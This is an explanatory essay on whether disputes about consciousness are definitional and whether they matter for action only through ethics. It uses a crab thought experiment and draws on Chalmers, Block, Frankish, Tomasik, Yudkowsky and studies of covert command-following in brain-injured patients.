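# Do questions about consciousness matter for action? Eliminativism and the choice of which systems to care about

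## Consciousness, eliminativism and moral concern: the terms

Consciousness, in the sense that most puzzles philosophers of mind, is what mental life feels like, such as the hurt of a burn or the taste of coffee. Philosophers disagree about what it is, which animals have it, and even whether it exists. Eliminativists deny that it exists as people usually conceive it, or propose to replace the word with more exact descriptions. The dispute has practical implications because many people think an animal or a machine matters morally only if it can feel.

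Suppose two biologists, Ruth and Owen, know every neuron and connection in a crab and can predict what it will do in any circumstances. They agree that it guards an injured leg and abandons a good shelter after repeated shocks there, and they agree on which cells cause this behavior. Yet Ruth says the crab is conscious, and Owen says it isn't. Another experiment won't settle their disagreement, since they already expect the same result from every experiment.

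What do Ruth and Owen disagree about, and what would either of them do differently? Perhaps Ruth stuns a crab before she boils it and Owen doesn't. But Owen might stun it too, from habit or because a guest asks him to, and then their disagreement wouldn't show in how they cook it.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

They may mean different things by the word. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel" concept and distinguished two notions within it. One of them, phenomenal consciousness, is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state such as pain. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity, and that the most anyone can do is offer rough synonyms and point to examples such as seeing, hearing or having a pain.

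Block defined a state as access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He did not make speech a requirement, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. This means that crabs could also have them.

Phenomenal and access consciousness usually go together, so Block looked for cases that would separate them, starting with blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often have a blind area in their visual field. When a line is flashed there, they say they saw nothing, but some can reliably guess whether it was vertical or horizontal when pressed. Block's working assumption was that these patients don't experience the line (phenomenal consciousness) and can't reason from it until they hear their own guess (access consciousness). He then imagined "superblindsight", in which a patient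 learns to prompt himself and simply knows that there is a line, while insisting that he sees nothing. The state of his visual system would then be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block did not claim to know of any real case.

Block also described the reverse case, in which someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his account, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

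Access consciousness concerns how a system uses information, and Ruth and Owen already agree about that in the crab's case. Both know whether signals from the injured leg reach whatever mechanism picks the crab's next move. Block conceded that the concept of access has unclear boundaries, so they might still quibble over whether a crab's decisions count as "rational control". But they think they disagree about whether the crab is conscious in another sense. When Ruth calls the crab conscious, she means that there is something it is like to be the crab.

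### The hard problem and zombies

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated the "easy" problems of consciousness from a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, directs its attention or reports its own states. Chalmers guessed that they would take a century or two of work, but called them easy because explaining an ability means finding the mechanism that performs it, and scientists know how to look for mechanisms. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers contrasted this with asking how DNA is a gene, which someone who already accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information would ask only if they misunderstood the word "gene". In Chalmers's view, a person who accepts a full account of how a brain discriminates and reports can still ask why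 it feels like anything without making that kind of mistake. Ruth and Owen are asking a slightly different question. They want to know which systems have experience, and a person could in principle have a reliable list of the conscious animals without knowing why any of them are conscious.

A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. It matches the original molecule for molecule and behaves the same way, even talking about its feelings, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist. The dispute is over whether they are possible in some broader sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* sets it out at length. Saul Kripke illustrated it by asking whether God, having just created the whole physical universe, had more work to do before there was consciousness in it. Physicalists,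 who think that everything is physical, must answer no, while their opponents answer yes. The simplest argument for yes has three steps: zombies are conceivable, meaning that nobody can rule them out by reasoning alone; whatever is conceivable is possible; and if zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical. Ruth and Owen can apply the same test to their crab by imagining a second one, identical atom for atom, that feels nothing when the water boils.

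### The main positions

*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) gives the standard classification of theories of consciousness, sorting them into six types, A to F. Chalmers says that he thinks the materialist types are mistaken, but people on all sides use his labels. Another thought experiment, which he takes from Frank Jackson, helps to distinguish the types. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. One day she sees red. Does she learn anything? Ruth and Owen are in much the same position with the crab, because they have all the physical facts and the question is whether anything remains for them to find out.

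Property dualists think that Mary learns a new fact. They hold that phenomenal properties are fundamental features of the world, as mass and charge are, and that basic laws of nature connect them to physical properties. On this view, zombies are possible, though not under the laws of our world. Dualists disagree about whether experience affects matter (type D) or not (type E). Both types think that Ruth and Owen disagree about a real fact, and that to learn it they would need to know the laws linking bodies to experience as well as everything about the crab's body.

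Type-B materialists hold that consciousness is physical, although nobody can deduce this from the physical facts by reasoning alone. They usually compare it to water. The concepts of water and H2O are different, and chemists had to discover that both refer to the same substance. In the same way, they say, the concept of pain and some concept from neuroscience may refer to the same state. On this view, zombies are conceivable but impossible, and Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Chalmers replies that someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that water is H2O, whereas the type-B materialist has to accept the identity of pain with a brain state as a starting point. Applied to the crab, the view implies that Ruth and Owen have already described the state that decides the matter in neural terms, but cannot tell from the description that it is the one that feels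 like something.

Property dualists and type-B materialists are realists about consciousness. They think that whether a system is conscious is a fact independent of anyone's definitions or attitudes.

Type-A materialists hold that once all the physical and functional facts are known, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. On reflection, they say, zombies aren't even conceivable, and Mary gains at most a new ability, such as recognising red when she sees it. Some are analytic functionalists, who define consciousness by what it does (access, report, control of behaviour) and conclude that it exists. Others are eliminativists, who reserve the word for something beyond those functions and conclude that there is no such thing. Chalmers regards the difference as terminological, since both groups accept the same functions and deny that there is anything further. Brian Tomasik, whose eliminativism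 is also type-A, contrasts it on his website Reducing Suffering with a "naive" view that he equates with type B. For a type-A materialist, there is no hidden fact about the crab for Ruth and Owen to find. One of them may have reasoned badly from the facts they share, or they may mean different things by "consciousness".

Type-C materialists think that the gap between physical facts and experience is deep but will eventually close. Chalmers thinks this position collapses into one of the other types. Type-F monists think that the inner nature of physical stuff is experience, or some simpler ingredient of it.

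Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist because the brain misrepresents its own states. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, introduces the view with a comparison to psychokinesis. A scientist who sees someone appear to move objects by thought could revise physics, explain the feat by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Illusionists take the third approach to consciousness. They argue that introspection gives people a partial and distorted view of complicated physical states in their heads, so that those states appear as simple inner feels. Frankish calls the physical properties that trigger this misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal".

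Frankish uses the term weak illusionism for a milder position, which holds that phenomenal properties, or feels, are real and that people are wrong only about some of their features, such as their being private or impossible to put into words. He defends strong illusionism, which holds that there are no phenomenal properties at all. He replaces the hard problem with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experience seems to have phenomenal properties without assuming anywhere in the explanation that it does.

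If illusionism is right, people are zombies in the technical sense, because they lack phenomenal consciousness, which zombies lack by definition. But Frankish denies that a zombie would have no inner life. On his view, having an inner life just is having the sort of introspection that produces the illusion of phenomenal consciousness. An illusionist could still ask whether and how a crab's nervous system represents its own states to itself, which Ruth and Owen already know.

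### Two kinds of eliminativism

"Eliminativism" about consciousness covers two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, call them entity eliminativism and discourse eliminativism. An entity eliminativist says that consciousness does not exist. A discourse eliminativist says that scientists should stop talking about consciousness and building research around it, because such talk is misleading or unproductive and there is a better alternative.

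The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates the two kinds of elimination with demons and weeds. Demons are an example of the first kind. Nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder is remotely like an evil spirit, so people concluded that demons never existed. Weeds are a candidate for the second kind. They exist, but "weed" groups plants by what gardeners dislike, and botanists have no use for the category. Early eliminativists about the mind did not always distinguish the two kinds. Richard Rorty suggested in 1965 both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes, and William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that no one can consistently hold both views.

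One can also deny that something exists and still use the word for it. The physicist Ernst Mach, as Irvine and Sprevak recount, did not believe in atoms but thought physicists should keep using the idea because it helped them predict. Frankish has a similar attitude to everyday talk about feelings. A theatregoer who calls Lear's anguish heart-breaking is making a sensible remark, though there was no anguish on the stage. Partly for this reason, Frankish avoids the label "eliminativist". Irvine and Sprevak apply it to him anyway, in the entity sense, and think he avoids it for rhetorical reasons.

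An entity eliminativist would tell Ruth and Owen that neither they nor the crab has the consciousness Ruth is talking about. A discourse eliminativist would advise them to drop the word "conscious" from their papers and report what they agree on: the guarded leg, the abandoned shelter and the cells involved. Discourse eliminativism as Irvine and Sprevak define it concerns only serious science, so it leaves open how Ruth and Owen should talk in everyday conversation or when they argue about how to treat the crab.

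### Moral status and sentientism

People outside philosophy care about these questions mainly because the answers may affect which entities have moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Kant argued against cruelty to animals because it might teach people to be cruel to one another. That gives Owen a reason to be gentle with crabs, but it does not give the crabs moral status, because the reason is for the sake of other people.

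Philosophers disagree about what moral status involves. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them, if a crab has moral status, its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Others think moral status creates duties owed to the crab itself, which can hold even when breaking them would produce more good overall. Some of this second group also accept that moral status can come in degrees, so that a crab could have some and a person more.

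Sentientism is the view that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it is phenomenally conscious. Peter Singer, quoted by the philosopher Robert Jones, writes that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. Some sentientists follow Singer in counting only experiences that feel good or bad, while others think that neutral ones, such as seeing a patch of grey, can matter too. According to Delon, in *Agential value*, sentientism is widely accepted in writing about moral status, though not always openly stated. Delon thinks that agency is a second, independent source of moral status, so a creature that acted for itself but felt nothing might still count.

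For a sentientist, the disagreement between Ruth and Owen matters for action. If Owen is right, a cook who drops a live crab into boiling water does it no wrong, however much it thrashes. But if Ruth is right, any crab cooked this way may have a moral claim on the cook.

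## What makes a question definitional

A question is definitional when its rival answers agree on all the facts and differ only in how they use a word. Before Ruth and Owen argue about how to cook the crab, for example, they might check whether they disagree about the crab or only about the word "conscious". A fairly simple test for definitional questions works well on tables and falling trees, but philosophers disagree about whether it works on consciousness.

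### The falling tree

In an essay called *Disputing Definitions*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two characters, Albert and Barry, arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near enough to hear it. Albert says that it does, because the falling trunk sends vibrations through the air. Barry says that it doesn't, because nobody hears it. They consult a dictionary, which lists both meanings of "sound". But they agree about what happens in the forest. Both would expect a microphone there to record the vibrations, and neither thinks that anyone is there to hear them.

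Yudkowsky then imagines a time traveller who asks Albert and Barry, before their argument starts, how they would define "sound". Neither much cares. Albert says any definition will do if people stick to it, and Barry suggests tossing a coin. The traveller advises them to use two new words, "alberzle" for what Albert means and "bargulum" for what Barry means. When the question comes up, Barry says the tree makes an alberzle but not a bargulum, and asks what the next question is.

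In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky turns this into general advice, named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. People who are stuck on a word should avoid it and its synonyms, and instead describe what they expect to observe or how the thing works inside. This can also expose a disagreement hidden by a shared word. Albert and Barry might both say that Socrates is human, but Albert means someone who dies after drinking hemlock, while Barry means someone who survives it. They seem to agree until they have to say, without using the word, what will happen when Socrates drinks hemlock.

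### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a more careful version of the test. He starts with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. James said that the man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

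Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. A dispute can be verbal even if one side is wrong about the meaning. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true, and a man says she lied because he thinks every false statement is a lie. He has misunderstood the word "lie". But if he and the friend who corrects him agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how much blame she deserves, Chalmers counts their dispute as verbal.

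On this definition, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Two people who saw exactly how the squirrel moved may have a verbal dispute about whether the man went round it. Two others may have a factual dispute about the same sentence because one of them thinks the animal was a mouse. So "is the crab conscious?" could be a factual question for people who disagree about how a crab's nerves work, and a definitional one for Ruth and Owen, who agree about that.

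Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without those words that the two sides still disagree about. This new disagreement must be about more than words, and it must be part of the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it was, apart from one kind of exception.

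Step 2 requires the new disagreement to be part of the old one because people who disagree about one thing often disagree about others. As a rough guide, Chalmers says, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. It doesn't count if it would do this only by settling how to use the word. For example, two astronomers who agree on Pluto's size and orbit might still argue about whether their profession should respect tradition. Resolving that argument might settle whether they call Pluto a planet, but they wouldn't learn anything about Pluto.

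A factual dispute can continue after both sides stop using the disputed word. Chalmers's example is a disagreement over whether O.J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his ex-wife, was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", the two sides can still disagree about whether he attacked her with a knife. Blood evidence or a witness might help them settle that, but a definition of "murderer" wouldn't.

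Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. But Chalmers points out that what a word means may still matter. The meaning of "murder" or "marriage", for example, can seriously affect people's lives because laws use those words.

### Tables and water

Tomasik thinks Ruth and Owen's question is definitional. On the website Reducing Suffering, he compares asking whether a digital mind is conscious to asking whether a rock is a table. A family eating lunch off a flat rock at the beach might argue about whether it is a table, since it holds their food as a table would but has no legs and wasn't built by anyone. If they stopped using the word "table", they would have nothing left to argue about, because they already agree on the rock's shape and on where their food is.

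It would be odd to protest that we still don't know whether the rock is *really* a table, and an example from Chalmers shows why. If a rich eccentric offered a prize on the condition that the man in James's story really went round the squirrel, the question would matter, but people would settle it by investigating how the words "go round" are used. Ordinarily nobody cares about the exact position of some particle either, but if the path of an asteroid came to depend on it, people would have to study the particle, because studying words wouldn't help.

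The rock is a hard case because of how concepts like "table" work. Tomasik draws on Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). Yudkowsky pictures every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property, such as mass or shape, so that similar objects lie close together. Robins and sparrows form a dense cluster, penguins and ostriches lie further out, and Abraham Lincoln is much further away. The word "bird" refers to the cluster, which has no sharp edge and need not be defined by properties that every bird has and everything else lacks. Tomasik thinks "conscious" works the same way. Human minds are at the centre, and people can reasonably draw the line to include or exclude some animals and programs. He adds that everything resembles a conscious mind at least slightly, but this is a weak claim, since by the same reasoning an atom is slightly like a table because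 both have mass.

A realist about consciousness can accept the cluster picture, because a space with a dimension for every property would include one for experience, if there is such a property. In that case Ruth and Owen would disagree about where the crab lies in the space, not about where to draw a line.

Adriano Mannino made a related objection in a discussion that Tomasik reports. He said that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and *this* is what he means by the word. Tomasik replies that pointing works for electrons because they are all physically identical, so one example settles what else counts as an electron. But minds differ, so someone who points at their own pain still has to say how similar another creature's state must be to count as pain. Mannino could answer that the state only has to hurt. Tomasik's reply works only if there is no single property of hurting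 that two different creatures could share, and Mannino disputes that.

Tomasik also compares consciousness with water, as type-B materialists do. People first knew water as clear stuff that fell from the sky and relieved their thirst, and only later as H2O. Similarly, he says, people first knew consciousness from their own case, as something that shifts from one topic to another and sometimes becomes unpleasantly intense, and neuroscientists are now finding out which brain processes it consists of. He then imagines a planet whose oceans contain a different chemical, ABC, which looks and behaves much like water. Someone could know everything about ABC and still choose either to call it water or not. Tomasik thinks functionalists, who would count anything that does the same job as a human brain as conscious, have this kind of dispute with people who reserve consciousness for one type of physical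 state. On his view, the two sides draw the boundaries of consciousness differently, but the underlying facts stay the same.

Whether the stuff in Earth's rivers is H2O was a matter for experiment, but whether to call ABC "water" is a matter of choice, because the chemistry of ABC already determines how it looks, flows and quenches thirst. The crab is a case like ABC only if the facts about its nervous system likewise determine everything about its consciousness. Tomasik says that they do, though he grants that this is harder to see than it is with water. But the features of consciousness that he derives from the brain, such as attending to things in sequence and telling stimuli apart, are ones Chalmers would put among the easy problems. A realist can therefore agree with Tomasik about all of them and still think that he has left out the feel of the pain.

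### The crab

Suppose Ruth and Owen now ban the word "conscious". Ruth tries saying that there is something it is like to be the crab, but people use that phrase to explain what "conscious" means, so she and Owen have to ban it too, along with "experience", "feels" and "hurts". She can still say that the crab guards its injured leg and abandons a shelter where it got shocks, but Owen agrees with that.

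Ruth and Owen may find that they meant different things by "conscious". Chalmers describes two communities, one that calls flies conscious and one that says only humans are. The first may be talking about the ability to tell things apart, and the second about the ability to reflect on one's own states. If Ruth and Owen differ like this, they can call the two abilities "conscious-1" and "conscious-2", agree that the crab has the first and lacks the second, and stop arguing.

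They might also discover that they still disagree about whether it is wrong to boil the crab alive. They can state this disagreement without any of the banned words. But it isn't clearly part of the original dispute, since Owen could come to think boiling is wrong for some other reason and still deny that the crab is conscious. Tomasik thinks ethical disagreements like this one make disputes about pain substantive, and that those disputes would be trivial without them.

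*Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the ban to a computer. The writer had called the computer obviously not conscious, and another user, Mark Friedenbach, had replied that it was probably more conscious than a flatworm. The writer later struggled to find anything the two of them disagreed about, since both would give the same account of what the computer could do and what information it could process. If they had disagreed about whether people can detect ultraviolet light, they could have run an experiment with blindfolds.

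The first reader to comment on the post reported a sense of their own presence, said this was what they meant by being conscious, and complained that the post never mentioned it. If Ruth and Owen both use "conscious" this way, they may still have a real disagreement after the ban, even though neither can state it.

### Bedrock concepts

This is the exception in step 3, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only descriptive word were "tall" and its speakers banned it, they could still disagree about someone's height, but they could no longer say what they disagreed about.

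English has many more words, but Chalmers thinks a few behave like "tall" in that language. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results) agree about everything that happens when someone breaks a promise, including who gains and who suffers, but one says breaking it was right and the other says it was wrong. If they ban "right" and "wrong", they can still argue about whether the person *ought* to have done it. If they ban "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Yet they don't seem to have been arguing only about a word. Chalmers gives "mice are conscious" as another example, since two people might agree about everything else to do with mice and still disagree about this.

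He calls such a dispute a bedrock dispute. It is substantive, but it does not rest on a disagreement in more basic terms. He calls the concepts that give rise to these disputes bedrock concepts, and his candidates include consciousness, some moral and logical concepts, and perhaps "I" and "now".

Chalmers thinks that people can rarely claim plausibly that a concept like "table", in the example of the family on the beach, is bedrock. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car, it is hard to believe that either is missing a fact about it. He admits that he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock, but he suggests some signs. One is that a concept keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts while resisting analysis itself. Thought experiments about zombies also provide evidence. If a person can coherently imagine all the physical facts without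 any experience, then describing the physical facts doesn't seem to be another way of saying that there is experience.

Tomasik parodies this argument in a dialogue about tables. A character called Alice says she can imagine an object with legs and a flat surface that people eat on, but that isn't a table. This is funny because the reader can't imagine such an object. But many readers think they can imagine a zombie, so the parody won't persuade them that the two cases are alike.

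People's views about which concepts are bedrock tend to follow from what they already think about consciousness. Chalmers says that realists may regard the concept of consciousness as bedrock, including type-B materialists, who think consciousness is physical. Type-A materialists disagree. Daniel Dennett, whom Chalmers cites, argues that once people have settled the questions about functions such as discrimination and verbal report, any further questions are empty. Both camps therefore expect Ruth and Owen to run out of things to say after the ban. If "conscious" is bedrock, they still disagree but can't put the disagreement in other words, and if it isn't, they have no disagreement left. Because the result is the same either way, the test can't show on its own that their question is definitional.

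Even if the concept is bedrock, it doesn't follow that there is a hidden fact about the crab. Chalmers allows that expressivists, who think moral words express attitudes rather than describe properties, could still treat moral concepts as bedrock. Similarly, if calling the crab conscious partly expressed an attitude towards it, Ruth and Owen's dispute could be about more than a word.

### Why the question can still feel open

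An eliminativist can reply that Ruth's feeling that there is something left to find out is a fact about her brain, and that psychologists should explain it as they would any other feeling. Yudkowsky argues for this approach in *Dissolving the Question*. He thinks a question can still feel open after a person has answered every part of it that has an answer. He offers a simplified model of how this could happen, though he warns that real brains are far more complex. The model is a network with an outer unit for each property of an object and a central unit for the category. The central unit is a useful shortcut, but it needn't correspond to anything in the object. When someone looks at the picnic rock, the outer units for "flat", "holds food" and "no legs" all have definite values, but the central unit for "table" may still be between on and off. To the person, this would feel like an unanswered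 question about the rock.

Yudkowsky wants a step-by-step account of how a brain produces the feeling that the falling tree either really makes a sound or doesn't, with no step that is itself confusing. He doesn't think it is enough to prove that a question is meaningless, because people may still feel confused after they accept the proof. He also doesn't think it is enough to suggest why the confusion exists. Perhaps people who gave up arguments about words used to lose status, so humans evolved a taste for such arguments. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show how a brain produces the feeling. Yudkowsky and Nesov write in *How An Algorithm Feels* that saying "An algorithm does it!" might as well be an appeal to magic.

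For consciousness, the account would have to cover more than borderline cases. The hovering unit could explain why Ruth feels unsure about the crab, but her idea of pain comes from her own life. When she burned her hand, it hurt, and now she wonders whether anything like that happens to the crab. Her own case wasn't borderline, so the central unit would have been firmly on. The eliminativist therefore has to explain why she is so sure about her own pain, and why she thinks a complete description of her brain would leave it out. The explanation can't assume that she has the kind of experience she thinks she has, which is the condition Frankish sets for a solution to the illusion problem. Tomasik outlines such an explanation, but he concedes that neuroscientists' models don't yet trace where a thought like "Wow, I have phenomenal experience" comes from.

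Yudkowsky also says that when someone has really dissolved a question, no feeling of a question remains, and that even vague dissatisfaction is a warning. By this standard Tomasik hasn't finished, since he admits he still finds it rather weird that consciousness is just a collection of physical algorithms. But the standard seems too strict. Tomasik compares the feeling of being conscious to seeing a face in toast, and people still see the face when they know it is toast. Ruth's question might still feel open to her even after someone had fully explained the feeling.

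A complete explanation would still have to give Ruth a reason to distrust the feeling. Explaining why someone believes a thing doesn't usually show that they are wrong. Light and nerve signals can explain why Owen believes there is a crab in the bucket, and Owen is still right. But the crab is part of that explanation. If a full explanation of Ruth's belief about her pain included only neural activity, she would have the same belief whether or not there was a further feel, and her belief would be poor evidence of one. This is a serious problem for a dualist. A type-B materialist can reply that the pain *is* some of that activity, so the explanation did include it, under another name. The eliminativist would then also have to show that no single feature of Ruth's brain activity is both what her word "pain" refers to and something a crab must either have or lack.

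## The argument that definitional questions about consciousness matter only through ethics

Ruth and Owen agree on all the facts, yet Ruth may stun the crab before cooking it and Owen may cook it live. In an exchange with Adriano Mannino on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argued that ethics gives such disputes their substance. Mannino had objected that if "pain" were just a label for certain behaviour, two people who swapped the labels "pain" and "pleasure" couldn't disagree about anything, which he found implausible. Tomasik replied that they would also disagree about how to respond. "Absent ethics," he added, "I agree it would be a trivial semantic dispute."

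Tomasik takes the same attitude to other definitions. He thinks an altruist would not act differently after learning whether every justified true belief counts as knowledge, or what exactly makes something a chair. He sees working out which minds matter as fundamentally the same kind of exercise, but worth doing because it affects whom people help. In Reducing Suffering's *Prudential Arguments Regarding the Problem of Consciousness*, he gives this as the direct reason he has thought about the topic so much.

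### The steps of the argument

The argument behind Tomasik's remark goes roughly like this:

1. When people agree on everything else about the crab, the question of whether it is conscious is definitional.
2. The rival answers to a definitional question agree on all the facts, including what would happen after any action.
3. Which action is best for someone depends on what would happen after each one, and on how they value those results.
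4. So an answer to a definitional question can change which action is best only if the person's values refer to the disputed word. They must rank the same results differently according to whether the word applies.
5. The only values that refer to the word "conscious" are moral ones.
6. So the question of whether the crab is conscious matters for action only through ethics.

Realists about consciousness reject step 1, because they think Ruth and Owen disagree about a fact. But steps 2 to 4 are about definitional questions in general, and a realist can accept them for questions about tables and squirrels.

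Step 3 can cover people who don't judge acts by their results, if "what would happen" includes the act itself. A follower of Kant, for example, might hold that it is wrong to boil a conscious creature alive however well things turn out. This rule contains the word "conscious", so the definition of that word makes a difference to anyone who follows the rule, as step 4 allows.

One might also object to step 4 that words have effects. If Ruth tells her guests that the crab is conscious, some of them may leave the table. But she and Owen can both predict this without deciding whether the crab is conscious. Choosing a definition is also an action with effects. Tomasik mentions that people could define consciousness using the categories scientists find most useful. If one definition would lead neurologists to a treatment sooner, they would have an excellent reason to adopt it, and whether it would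 do so is a factual question about research. So people can have non-moral reasons to use a word a certain way, even when it makes no difference to them whether the crab is "really" conscious.

### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts measure how much a question matters to someone by the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines as the benefit of learning how some uncertain matter turns out before choosing. They often express this benefit in money, or as the most a person should pay for the answer. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a textbook chapter for managers, explains the idea with a clairvoyant who answers any question for a fee. The answer is worth nothing to a client who would make the same decision whatever it was.

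In symbols, let U(a, x) be how good things are for the person if they do a and the uncertain matter turns out to be x. Then

value of information = E[max U(a, x)] − max E[U(a, x)]

where "max" means choosing the best action and E means the average over the possible values of x, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is how well the person does on average if they hear the answer and then choose. The second is how well they do if they have to choose without it.

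Suppose, in a variation on the story, that Owen does not yet know whether signals from a crab's legs ever reach the mechanism that picks its next move, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they do. He counts the bother of stunning a crab as a loss of 1, and boiling it unstunned as a loss of 10 if the signals get through and 0 if they don't. Without knowing the answer, he leaves the crab unstunned, because his average loss from doing so is 0.5, which is less than 1. If the clairvoyant tells him the truth first, he stuns the crab only when the signals get through, and his average loss falls to 0.05, so the answer is worth 0.45 to him. But if a guest is going to insist on stunning, Owen will stun the crab whatever he hears, and the answer is worth nothing.

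Now suppose that Owen knows all about the signals and asks the clairvoyant only whether the crab is conscious, so x stands for whether the word "conscious" applies. If Owen's losses depend only on the signals, U(a, x) is the same for both values of x, the two terms of the formula are equal, and he should pay nothing for the answer. If he instead counts a loss of 10 when the word applies and 0 when it doesn't, and gives the word a 5% chance of applying, the answer is again worth 0.45. But the clairvoyant could probably find the answer only by checking how the word is defined.

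A question is decision-relevant when at least one possible answer would change what the asker should do. Under the formula, a true answer then has positive value if the asker gives that possible answer some chance of being right. Step 4 amounts to the claim that a definitional question isn't decision-relevant for anyone whose values leave out the disputed word.

### Valuing a process and valuing a word

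Suppose Ruth and Owen know that an unstunned crab thrashes in the pot for two minutes while signals from its damaged tissue override everything else it might do, and that none of this happens in a stunned crab. Ruth objects to what happens in those two minutes, whatever it is called. If a linguist proved that English speakers don't apply "conscious" to crustaceans, that would give her no reason to stop stunning crabs.

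Owen says he cares only about the welfare of whatever is conscious, so for him everything depends on how "conscious" is defined. If the word covers the crab, the two minutes are a serious matter, and if it doesn't, he can ignore them.

Owen probably cares about some property that he thinks the word "conscious" names. He can hardly care about whatever English speakers call conscious, because the crab would then gain or lose its claim on him as usage shifted. If the property is physical or functional, such as the ability to keep track of one's own injuries, he can describe it and check whether the crab has it without using the word. If it is a further property that no such description captures, he is a realist and rejects step 1. If he hasn't made up his mind, he needs to work out what he cares about. In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik says that anyone who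 sets out to reduce suffering faces a choice of this kind.

A variation on Tomasik's example of water and ABC shows how a word can end up in someone's values. In this version, people have an ethical code that forbids fouling water. When they reach the planet with oceans of ABC, they start to argue about whether ABC is really water, even if every chemist agrees about its properties. As Tomasik points out, they might care about ABC even if they decide to call it "water2". On Earth, they never needed to ask whether they were protecting H2O or something that people can drink and fish can live in, because the water in their rivers was both.

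This view leaves many factual questions for biologists to answer. Tomasik compares "consciousness" with "justice". Once someone has defined justice, how just a given society is becomes a factual question, though people may still disagree about the definition. Similarly, a person might decide that suffering is bad because the creature is aware of its own painful signals, in some carefully specified sense. Whether insects have that awareness would then be an open factual question, and the answer could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spray a field.

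### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

Step 5 looks like the weakest part of the argument, because people seem to have many reasons besides ethics to care whether something is conscious. Doctors, for instance, need to know whether a patient who lies motionless after a brain injury is conscious, and nobody would dismiss that as a question about the meaning of a word.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with such injuries at six centres. Examiners who didn't know the scan results tested each patient at the bedside on a standard scale. Within a week of this test, researchers asked the patient to perform a mental task, such as imagining that they were playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while recording brain activity with functional MRI, scalp electrodes (EEG) or both. Of the 241 patients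 who had not followed any command at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to the commands on at least one type of recording. About half of those 60 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, and the rest had shown none.

A negative result from this method is weak evidence that a patient can't understand, because only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside responded on a recording. The centres also recruited and tested patients differently, and the share of unresponsive patients found to follow commands ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

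There may be false positives too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for detecting such responses in EEG and ran them on recordings from patients who had been given no command. Three methods wrongly classified between 14% and 23% of the patients as responding, and the other seven classified 7% or fewer that way. One of the three treated related measurements as if they were independent. When the researchers corrected this, its false-positive rate in new patients fell from 23% to under 1%, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. They did not recheck the 60 patients of Bodien and colleagues, so the true number there could be lower, or it could be higher because the method misses many people.

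Researchers can make and correct mistakes of this kind because there is a fact about whether a patient heard a command and responded to it. Two doctors who stopped using the word "conscious" could still disagree about that fact, and the answer would change what they expect to happen next. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, cites a study of unresponsive patients. A year after their injury, those who had followed commands covertly were over four times as likely as the others to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. Even a hospital manager who cared only about freeing the bed would want to know the result. The case isn't a counterexample to the argument, because the argument is about definitional questions and this question is factual.

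Families also ask Hawkins, a specialist in palliative care for patients with brain disorders, whether the patient can feel pain. A patient's ability to imagine tennis on request doesn't settle this. An eliminativist would say that once doctors know everything about how the patient's brain handles injury and sound, what remains of the family's question is definitional. It clearly matters to the family, but through love and moral concern, as we would expect from step 4. Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all such patients, including those who show no response on a scan. If a doctor gives it in every case, the scan doesn't affect that decision, though it may be very valuable for deciding whether to continue life support.

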